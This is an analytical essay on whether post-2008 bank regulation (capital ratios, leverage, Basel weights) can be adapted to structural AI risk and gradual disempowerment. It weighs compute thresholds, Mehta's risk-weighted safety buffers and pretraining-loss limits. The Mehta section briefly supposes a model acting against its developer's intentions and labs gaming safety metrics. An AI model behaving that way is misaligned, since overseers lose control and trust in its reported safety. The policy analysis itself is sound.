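# Financial systemic risk and structural AI risk: which regulatory lessons carry over

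## Background: systemic risk in finance and structural risk from AI

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails because its parts are connected or exposed to the same shock. Economists developed the idea mainly for banking. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators adopted rules to limit this risk, including requirements for more capital to absorb losses, tests of how banks would fare in a deep recession, and plans for closing a large bank without a panic. Structural AI risk, a newer idea, is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. One version of it is gradual disempowerment, the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

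Some writers on AI policy see a resemblance between systemic risk in finance and structural risk from AI, and want regulators to do for AI what they did for banks. Whether regulators can do this depends on how the financial rules work and what conditions they require, both of which stem from the financial crisis.

### How the crisis spread

The loan losses that set off the crisis were large, but not large enough to explain what followed. American house prices fell, borrowers with weak credit stopped paying, and banks wrote off several hundred billion dollars of bad loans. The US stock market then lost about $8 trillion between October 2007 and October 2008. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) tries to explain how the loan losses led to the much larger stock market losses.

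The crisis was partly due to common exposure, meaning that many firms held the same kind of asset. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them, supposedly to investors better able to bear the risk. But banks were also among the most eager buyers of these securities, so much of the risk stayed in the banking system. The statistical models behind the securities' high credit ratings assumed that house prices in different regions would not fall together. This assumption looked reasonable because the United States had seen no nationwide fall since the Second World War, but then prices fell across the country.

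Fire sales followed, in which firms that needed cash sold assets at whatever price they could get. In Brunnermeier's example, an investor buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. When the assets fall to $95 million, the investor bears the whole loss, which leaves it with $5 million of its own money. To get back to ten dollars of assets for every dollar of its own, it has to cut its holdings to $50 million. A $5 million loss has led to a $45 million sale, at a time when other investors who understand these assets are probably in the same position. Their sales push the price down further, which causes losses for everyone who still holds the assets. Lenders add to the pressure by lending less against the same collateral once prices start to swing.

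Runs then deepened the crisis. Investment banks had come to rely on loans they had to renew every day, and the share of their assets financed overnight roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007. Lenders who can withdraw at short notice have reason to do so before the others, even when the bank would survive if everybody stayed. Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century. Bear Stearns, an investment bank with about 150 million open trades, lost its funding within days in March 2008, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped arrange its sale over a weekend because a sudden failure would have hit so many other firms. That September, officials let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Many money market funds, which savers considered as good as cash, took losses, and within days the Federal Reserve was putting $85 billion into the insurer AIG.

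### Safe firms in an unsafe system

Bank regulation before the crisis was mostly microprudential, meaning it aimed to keep each firm safe. *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) uses a simple calculation to show how this can go wrong even when every bank obeys the rules. A bank has $100 of assets and $6 of capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses first. It loses $2, and the regulator wants it to restore its capital to 6 percent of assets. The bank can either raise $2 from investors or keep its remaining $4 of capital and shrink its assets to $66.67.

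When one bank is in trouble for reasons of its own, the regulator need not care whether it raises new capital or shrinks, because healthier competitors will take over the lending. The choice matters a great deal when most banks have suffered the same loss. If they all shrink together, companies cannot get loans, and the market fills with assets that few people have the money to buy. The economy is then worse off, even though each bank is safer by the regulator's own measure.

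Banks have reasons not to protect the system from this. Once a crisis has begun, much of the benefit of new capital goes to a bank's existing creditors, so its shareholders would rather the bank shrink than raise capital. Before a crisis, short-term debt is cheap, and a bank that takes on more of it does not bear the full cost, because its forced sales in a bad year will lower the price of assets that other banks also hold. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Hanson and colleagues stress that this one would justify regulation even if governments insured no deposits.

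Regulators respond to systemic risk with macroprudential regulation, which aims to protect the stability of the financial system as a whole rather than the safety of each firm. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (IMF-FSB-BIS, 2016), a joint paper by three international financial bodies, distinguishes vulnerabilities that build up over time, as in a credit boom, from those that lie in the links between firms at a given moment. Regulators now have many tools for addressing both kinds. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability, lists most of the following tools.

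- The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks must build in a credit boom and may use in a downturn.
- Systemic surcharges oblige the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital than other banks.
- Leverage limits cap a bank's total assets as a multiple of its capital, however safe the assets appear.
- Liquidity rules make banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a period when nobody will fund them.
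- Borrower limits restrict how much people may borrow relative to their income or the value of the home they are buying.
- Exposure limits cap what one bank can lose through its dealings with another firm.
- In a stress test, supervisors work through an imagined severe recession to find out which banks would run short of capital.
- Resolution plans set out how the authorities would wind down a failing bank while its essential services carry on.

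The lender of last resort, a much older arrangement, backs many of these. In this role, a central bank lends to sound institutions when nobody else will.

Most items on the list are regulatory levers, which are rules that change behaviour when a measured quantity crosses a set level. How far they regulate the whole system is disputed. Kress and Zhang (2024) call the dominant tools "supersized versions" of the old microprudential ones, and think that they still miss the connections between firms, as in the panic after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. This is a warning for anyone who wants to copy the rules, because requiring a bigger cushion from each firm does not by itself regulate the system.

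### Structural AI risk

The structural view of AI risk began as a criticism of the usual practice of sorting AI's dangers into misuse and malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that these categories capture only the last step in a longer chain of causes. They illustrate this with the railways of 1914. On one well-known reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Nobody had misused the railways, and they worked as intended, though historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

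Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person had behaved differently. If not, it makes more sense to study how conditions became so dangerous than to look for the event that triggered the disaster.

Their most concrete case is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More careful engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

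The crash was also an accident in the ordinary sense, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the category of structural risk has vague boundaries if it simply means risks in which structural causes matter most. This vagueness does limited harm to regulation, because the useful part is the test of whether changing one actor's conduct would change the risk. If it would barely do so, regulating actors one at a time will barely change the risk either. Likewise, no single bank could have stopped the fire sales of 2008 by refusing to sell.

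### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of a structural risk from AI. They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do.

Part of the answer is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that the systems' need for people in order to run at all matters more and gets less notice. Employers need workers and have to pay them, and workers spend their wages on things that people want. In the United States, labour has taken around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can stall or refuse to comply. Even a harmful ideology needs living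 followers, and one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

AI could reduce the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others, but a system that can do nearly all mental work would leave them far fewer tasks to move on to. Companies that insist on human decisions would then lose business to companies that do not, and governments would feel similar pressure from rival states. Giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle is called delegation, and each instance of it may be sensible. The argument does not assume that any AI system deceives its owner, seeks power or disobeys instructions.

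As employers and governments come to need people less, people lose influence over them. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that has another workforce ready. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Political scientists have found that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

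Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters cannot rely on politics to correct the economic effects of AI, because the state and the economy are both under pressure to do without people. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would not depend on them for its revenue. Companies that had grown rich on AI could also spend their money on shaping law and public opinion.

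They describe a milder and a harsher outcome of this process. In the milder one, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but have less and less say in where the economy and the state are going. In the harsher one, people can no longer secure basic necessities because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and materials. Either outcome could be permanent in practice, because people would have lost the means to reverse it.

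This argument rests on incentives and uses history as illustration. The claim that competition rewards delegation is easy to believe. The step from systems no longer needing people to no longer serving them is harder to accept, because institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals and army, so neither Norway nor any other past case shows what happens when that need is gone. Kulveit and colleagues also lack an agreed way to tell how far the process has gone, though they suggest some measures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces.

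### Two other meanings of systemic risk

Structural risk from AI is different from the risk that AI will cause an ordinary financial crisis, which Cecchetti and colleagues examine. They trace financial systemic risk to five sources: funding that can be withdrawn faster than a firm can sell its assets, common exposures, connections between firms, services with too few suppliers, and leverage, which is total assets divided by capital. They then ask how AI might make each one worse. If many banks rely on the same model, for instance, a flaw in it could push them all into the same bad position at once, and automated trading could leave little time to intervene. They conclude, with qualifications, that today's macroprudential tools can handle these risks. That is plausible for harm that passes through banks' balance sheets, where the tools already apply, but it gives little reason to expect the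 same for other kinds of harm. The two subjects overlap only where Cecchetti and colleagues discuss a reliance on AI, which may yet come, so complete that people can no longer do the tasks themselves. They accept that this could have lasting effects on society even if the AI behaved ethically, but their interest is in its effect on financial stability.

The second source of confusion is European law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the Act, this risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this reverses the financial meaning. Systemic risk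 in finance comes from how the parts of a system affect one another, whereas the Act treats it as a property of a single part. The definition could therefore miss a modest model embedded deep in hospitals or power grids, but would cover a huge model that hardly anyone uses. It fits gradual disempowerment even less well, because that risk depends on how much people have handed over to AI, and a model's size is a poor measure of that.

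### The argument for borrowing from finance

People who want to carry the financial rules over to AI seldom lay out their reasoning step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. In finance and in AI alike, many actors make choices that are reasonable for each of them and leave much of the cost to others, so danger builds up even while each actor looks sound.
2. Rules that check one actor at a time will miss much of that danger.
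3. After 2008, financial regulators developed rules that respond to the state of the whole system and take effect before a crisis.
4. The conditions that let those rules work in finance also hold for AI, or regulators could bring them about.
5. Regulators should therefore adapt those rules to AI.

The first premise holds only loosely. Both cases share a pattern of private gain and public harm, but nothing in the AI case obviously corresponds to a bank failure. A banking crisis involves a visible breakdown, whereas in the milder form of gradual disempowerment, companies and ministries keep running, many of them better than before, and GDP may be growing fast.

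The second premise has good support. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that tests for dangerous capabilities and the safety policies of AI companies each deal with one model or one release, much as microprudential rules deal with one bank. It proposes adding a layer of buffers modelled on the Basel accords, the international standards for bank capital. However, it focuses on risk that builds up across AI laboratories, and a society could become dependent on AI even if every laboratory's models were safe. The third premise is the one Kress and Zhang would dispute.

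The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and even sympathetic writers have doubts about it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, an early case for learning from finance, recommends stress tests, stricter duties for the largest firms and internal checks like those in banks. But it concedes that financial risk models draw on a long record of past crises, which AI lacks.

The conditions that the fourth premise refers to are easiest to see in a simple lever, such as a rule that a bank's capital must stay above 6 percent of its assets. It relies on six things:

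1. A unit. Loans, bonds and office buildings all have a value in money, so a supervisor can add them up and compare the total with the bank's capital.
2. Visible exposures. An exposure is how much a person, firm or society stands to lose if something it relies on fails or turns against its interests. Banks have to report theirs.
3. A calibrated threshold. Hanson and colleagues get their 6 percent from the way asset values move: if a bank's assets lose more than that in only one quarter out of 200, capital of 6 percent brings the chance of failure in a quarter down to half a percent.
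4. A timing rule. Credit booms and then contracts, so regulators can ask for more capital in good years and allow banks to use it in bad ones. Settling this in advance also helps against delay, which is a standing temptation because, as IMF-FSB-BIS note, the costs of acting come at once and the benefits are uncertain.
5. A backstop. Capital need not cover every imaginable panic, because a central bank can lend to sound banks while the panic lasts.
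6. A justification. Financial crises destroy output, jobs and public money, and a regulator can set those losses against what the rule costs.

AI might have some of these and lack others, so each needs its own test. The unit comes first, because a threshold can't be set without one.

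## What bank capital does as a common unit

Regulators use a bank's capital to measure risk, but capital also absorbs losses and makes risk-taking costly to the bank's owners. These three functions are easy to confuse because the same dollars serve all of them, but a common unit for AI might serve only one.

### Measuring risk in money

Capital by itself is only an amount, so a regulator compares it with the size of the bank. The simpler comparison is the leverage ratio:

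Leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure

Total exposure is roughly the bank's assets, plus promises such as guarantees that do not appear among the assets but could cost the bank money. Leaving those promises aside, the leverage ratio is 1 divided by leverage, so a bank with leverage of 20 has a leverage ratio of 5 percent. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards. Its *Leverage ratio* currently sets the minimum at 3 percent, which allows leverage of about 33.

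In this ratio a dollar of government bonds counts the same as a dollar lent to a struggling restaurant. The risk-weighted capital ratio separates them:

Risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Each A is the amount the bank holds of one kind of asset, and each w is the weight for that kind, which is higher for riskier assets. The sum in brackets is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set the original weights. Bonds of the bank's own government could count at 0 percent, while short-term loans to other banks counted at 20 percent, home mortgages at 50 percent, and company loans at 100 percent.

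Suppose a bank with capital of 5 holds 20 of government bonds, 20 of short-term loans to banks, 40 of mortgages and 20 of company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 4 + 20 + 20 = 44, so its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is 11.4 percent. If it held 100 of company loans instead, the ratio would be 5 percent, although its leverage would still be 20. The minimum ratio was 8 percent in 1988 and still is. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, more than half of that minimum now has to be common equity, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits.

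Regulators keep both ratios because the weights can be wrong. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) describes the leverage ratio as a protection against this, particularly for complex assets with little data. Banks also have some room to manipulate the weights.

### Absorbing losses and deterring risk

Capital absorbs losses because the bank does not have to pay it back. When loans go bad, the bank still owes depositors and bondholders the full amount, but it owes shareholders no fixed amount. If a bank with capital of 5 loses 3, its creditors lose nothing.

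Some kinds of capital are better than others at keeping a bank lending after a loss. Hanson and colleagues compare two banks that each have $100 of assets and $6 of capital. The first bank's capital is all common equity. The second has $2 of common equity and $4 of preferred stock, whose holders rank ahead of ordinary shareholders. If each bank loses $3, its capital covers the loss and protects its creditors. But the loss uses up all of the second bank's common equity, so money from new shareholders would mostly go toward covering the preferred holders' losses. The second bank will therefore struggle to raise money and is more likely to shrink than the first, which is in a good position to keep lending.

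Capital deters bad gambles by making the bank's owners bear more of the losses. Suppose a bank with capital of 5 considers a gamble that has even odds of gaining 8 or losing 10. The gamble loses 1 on average, but the owners can lose only the 5 they have in the bank, so they gain 1.5 on average (half of 8 minus half of 5). The rest of the loss falls on the depositors or on whoever insures them, and insured depositors have little reason to object. With capital of 10, the owners would bear the entire loss and would turn the gamble down. The regulator gets this result without judging the gamble itself, which is a large advantage when banks make millions of loans.

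In 1984, before there was an international standard for bank capital, the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, proposed a capital rule. It explained that capital supports growth but also restrains "unjustified or imprudent expansion of assets".

Shareholders expect higher returns than lenders do, which is another reason bankers often call capital expensive. Hanson and colleagues answer that shares become safer as a bank's debts fall, so shareholders should accept a lower return. They estimate that even ten percentage points of extra capital would raise loan rates by only 0.25 to 0.35 percentage points. If they are right, capital can discourage bad gambles without discouraging much ordinary lending.

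### How one bank's loss reaches the others

Capital makes owners pay for their own bank's losses, but not for the losses their bank causes at other banks, which can be large. For example, a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 that loses 3 must sell 57 of its remaining 97 in assets, and use the money to repay debt, to return to its original leverage.

| | Before | After the loss | After the sale |
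|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| Debt | 95 | 95 | 38 |
| Capital | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Leverage | 20 | 48.5 | 20 |

A loss of 3 has led to a sale of 57, or 19 times the loss. In general, a bank that wants to return to its starting leverage L has to sell L − 1 times its loss. For Brunnermeier's investor, with leverage of 10, the multiple was 9. The multiple depends only on leverage, which is one reason regulators watch leverage closely.

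The figure of 57 holds only if the bank can sell at the going price. If many banks are selling, or if few buyers understand the assets, the price falls. This can hurt a second bank that has made no mistake of its own. If that bank also has assets of 100, all in the same securities, and capital of 5, a price fall of 1 percent costs it 1, and it must sell 19 to get back to leverage of 20. A fall of 5 percent wipes out its capital.

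These losses to other banks are the externality that Hanson and colleagues want regulation to correct. Borrowers suffer too. If a distressed security is cheap enough to offer a 20 percent return, a bank has little reason to lend to a company at a much lower rate.

The bank could avoid the sale by raising 2.85 of new capital, or the regulator could let it run with higher leverage for a while. Regulators set buffers above the minimum for this purpose, but the Bank of England finds that banks hesitate to use them, partly because they fear looking weak to investors. A buffer that a bank won't use can still protect its creditors if the bank fails, but it does little to prevent the sale.

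### What makes the unit usable

This example uses only arithmetic on sums of money. This is possible because capital has four properties, any of which a unit for AI could lack.

A supervisor can add a Danish mortgage to a Korean shipping loan, or one bank's losses to another's, because all of them are measured in money. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 standard for national accounts, uses money as the unit for every entry, including things that have only an estimated value. The 1988 accord made it possible to add promises too, by converting them into equivalent loans. For example, a guarantee of somebody's debt counted at its full value, and a bond guaranteeing that a builder would finish a job counted at half.

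Adding up capital across banks can still count the same money twice. If Bank A raises 10 from investors and spends 5 of it on new shares in Bank B, the two banks together report capital of 15, though outsiders have put in only 10. The 1988 negotiators worried that this "double-gearing" would help trouble spread from one bank to the next, but they left each country to decide whether banks had to subtract such holdings from their own capital.

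Both parties to a financial contract record it in their books. The Basel Committee defines a financial instrument as a contract that creates an asset for one party and a liability or an ownership stake for another. National accountants count two entries for each party. When Bank A lends 10 to Bank B, A has less cash and a new claim, while B has more cash and a new debt. A supervisor with access to both sets of books can check one against the other and see who would lose money if B failed.

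A bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital. This accounting identity makes capital whatever remains after subtracting debts from assets, and nobody can measure it separately. A bank that admits a loss of 3 must therefore report 3 less capital, unless it has raised more or falsifies another entry in its accounts. It also follows, as Hanson and colleagues point out, that a bank that has lost capital and will not shrink must either raise more or accept a lower capital ratio. The identity does not guarantee honest reporting, because a bank that is slow to admit that a loan has gone bad will overstate its capital even though its books balance.

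The last property is that the firm can change the number. A bank can do this by selling shares, holding back dividends or getting rid of assets. The unemployment rate might predict a bank's losses quite well, but it would be useless as a requirement because no bank can change it.

A regulator can even choose whether a bank that is short of capital raises more or shrinks its assets. Hanson and colleagues suggest measuring capital against this year's assets or last year's, whichever are larger. Under their rule, a bank that had assets of $100 last year, has $4 of capital left and needs 6 percent must raise $2, because selling assets now wouldn't reduce the capital it needs. American officials did something similar in the spring of 2009, when they gave each large bank that was short of capital a target in dollars. Bank of America had to raise $33.5 billion. Any bank that failed to raise the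 money privately would have had to take it from the Treasury and accept strict limits on executive pay. The banks raised nearly $60 billion of common equity within a few weeks and more than $125 billion by the end of the year.

### A unit built by agreement

Before the 1988 Basel accord, countries disagreed about which parts of a bank's balance sheet to call capital. The Basel Committee, whose members then came from twelve countries, wanted to make banks sounder and to stop differences in national rules from giving some countries' banks an advantage. The accord was a compromise, and much of the bargaining is visible in its text.

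Every member accepted shareholders' equity and published reserves as capital, which existed in every member country and appeared in banks' public accounts. This core had to make up at least half of a bank's capital. The rest could include items that only some countries recognised, such as hidden reserves, certain long-term debts and 45 percent of the unrealised gains on shares that a bank owned. A footnote in the accord records one member's objection that only the core should count.

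The weights were a compromise too. Long-term loans to banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted at 20 percent, while similar loans to banks elsewhere counted at 100 percent. This was partly because members of the European Community had promised to treat one another's governments and banks alike. Home mortgages got a low weight because they had "a very low record of loss in most countries", though American mortgages set off the financial crisis two decades later. The Committee admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements". It gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8 percent.

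American regulators wrote the accord into their own rules in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) replaced it, and Basel III followed the financial crisis. The definition of capital is still changing. One proposal in the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemakings* would make certain large American banks count unrealised gains and losses on some securities in their capital. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, published in July 2026, finds that countries still differ significantly in how they compute risk-weighted assets.

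This history is encouraging for AI in one way, because it shows that regulators can work with a partly arbitrary unit that they have to keep revising. But the negotiators in Basel argued over which lines of an existing balance sheet to count. Negotiators on AI could agree on weights and definitions, but they would first need an equivalent of the balance sheet to apply them to.

### Whether measurement alone would be enough

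A substitute for capital might need to do all three jobs, or measurement alone might be enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* borrows the word "buffer" for safety requirements that increase with risk. An AI laboratory with a riskier system would have to spend more time and money on safety work, go through more audits and accept tighter limits on deployment. These steps may well prevent harm, but none of them sets aside funds to absorb it. The proposal also acknowledges that AI capability has no accounting identity to audit.

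Regulators might need only a measure, because the law can supply the deterrent separately. Measuring carbon dioxide in tonnes neither absorbs damage nor charges the emitter anything, but it lets governments tax emissions. Bank supervisors already use measures that absorb no losses, such as the scores that identify systemically important banks. A regulator with a good measure of dependence on AI could base a charge or restriction on it. Absorbing losses is harder to arrange separately. An AI company could set aside money for damages, but it is unclear what anyone could set aside to cover a population's loss of influence.

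If the jobs are split, however, a unit that only measures has to track the danger more closely than capital does, because it offers no protection when it is wrong. A bank that raises capital only to satisfy the rule can still absorb larger losses, even if the regulator chose the wrong threshold, whereas an AI company that improves its score only to satisfy a rule may have changed nothing else.

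## Proposed units for AI: compute, prediction loss and composite scores

AI law already has a common unit, training compute, which is the number of operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Other proposals adjust compute for how much a model can do on its own, measure how well it predicts text, or combine its results on many tests into one score. To work the way capital does, a unit should have the same four properties: supervisors can add it up, a second party records it, an identity ties it to other figures, and the firm can change it.

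### Training compute

Compute does fairly well on all four. It is a count, so a supervisor can add up a lab's training runs or compare two labs. It also has something close to an accounting identity. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the main stage of training as:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words that it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. An auditor who knows the parameter and token counts can catch a badly wrong compute figure. If the lab rents its computers, the owner's bills provide a second record. The lab can choose how much compute to use before training starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists.

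The same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. If labs need only a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A threshold written to catch today's model would then miss an equally capable one.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. It expects the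 lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

The disclosure worries people who hope to enforce international agreements by monitoring large computing centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, and fears that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

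Inflation does little harm to a capital rule because a capital ratio divides dollars by dollars. A compute threshold is an absolute number, so regulators have to keep revising it or correct it for gains in efficiency. The usual correction is "effective compute", which multiplies the raw count of operations by the gain in efficiency since some base year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why no single number for this gain exists. In an example with invented figures, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A model's effective compute therefore depends on the scale used to measure the gain.

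### Compute weighted by autonomy and reach

The fullest translation of Basel III into rules for AI is Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, from July 2026. It covers the systems that AI labs use internally for research and production, on the grounds that these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Mehta takes six mechanisms from finance and looks for an AI equivalent for each.

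| In finance | Counterpart for AI | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers based on risk-weighted assets | Safety buffers based on three metrics | Riskier systems need more testing and independent audits |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | A class of systemically important AI institutions | The largest labs face the strictest rules, and small projects face few |
| Countercyclical buffers | Requirements that follow the pace of AI progress | Rules tighten when capability rises quickly and relax when it slows |
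| Public disclosure by banks | Public disclosure by labs | Outsiders can see compute use, safety results and incidents |
| Resolution plans | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model | Labs discover what depends on a model before an emergency |
| Technical expertise in central banks | A government unit with machine learning experts | Officials can check labs' claims for themselves |

Some of these proposals need no new unit, and some already exist in part. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute employs machine learning experts. The safety buffers are new and depend on the three metrics.

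Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 for a system that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the sector. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1. Mehta compares the result to risk-weighted assets.

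Cumulative Red-Team Hours adds up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives less weight to testers who depend on the lab or had limited access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model keeps to its safety rules under hostile prompts, on long tasks and in unfamiliar conditions. A model needs larger buffers if it scores low on either of these metrics or high on the first of the three.

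Mehta works through a hypothetical model that helps about 400 researchers inside a large lab. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, because other systems use some of what it writes. The calculation is:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The top tier, in this example, starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model seems to fall below it. But the lab has disclosed only some of the tools that the model can use, so its autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is uncertain as well, from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta's rule uses the cautious end of each range:

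3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

This puts the model in the top tier. Incomplete disclosure has cost the lab something, as Mehta intends.

The top tier requires 1,000 hours of testing, and the model has had 1,680. The lab's own staff did 1,200 of those hours, which count as 360 because their independence weight is 0.3. An outside contractor's 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32 because the institute had limited access. The weighted total is 588. The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The lab would have to isolate the model further from the network, stop it from writing to other systems until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

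The cautious rule gives labs a good reason to disclose more, but the numbers in the example are uncertain. The lower ends of the same ranges would give 1.65 × 10²⁵, only about a quarter of the figure Mehta uses. Mehta acknowledges that the tier boundaries and access weights are also placeholders.

Mehta did not design this metric to track society's dependence on AI, and using it that way would raise two further problems. First, autonomy and reach are measured relative to the leading system. If the most widely deployed model has 100 million users and another has 15 million, the second model's reach is about 0.15, and it would be the same if both had ten times as many users. The metric could therefore stay flat while society came to rely on AI. Second, because the formula multiplies its components, a system that only gives advice scores close to zero however many people follow the advice.

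Mehta concedes that "AI capital" is harder to verify than financial capital because it lacks an accounting identity. Mehta also concedes that labs face no market pressure equivalent to the constant reassessment of a bank's risk by its creditors and shareholders. AI capability can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors little time for judgement, and no lender of last resort could step in if the buffers failed. Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness, since a lab could improve its metrics without becoming safer. Mehta proposes remedies modelled on Basel's: standard tables for assigning autonomy and reach, publication of both the lab's own figure and the standard one, and outside audits.

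Mehta also anticipates the charge of false rigour, which holds that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and that ratios and tiers would reassure people without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta answers that the proposal copies the function of the financial rules, not their form, and that the metrics should be calibrated in trials and possibly rejected. This is a fair defence of a pilot scheme, but the trials would mostly measure how quickly labs and officials respond to a simulated theft or attack, which would not show whether a model with twice the Effective Compute-at-Risk is more dangerous.

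### Pretraining loss

A unit that measured the result of training would avoid the efficiency problem, because it would register better algorithms as well as more compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes such a unit. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, and the unit is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training. It averages over N tokens of text:

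Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, that word contributes −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A probability of 1 would contribute 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

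OpenAI published a chart of its models' loss from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reads the values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These losses mean that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

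Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction, and expects more of them at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Under this proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limits would be a regulatory lever, although the labs would have to impose them on themselves.

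Models could reach such a limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

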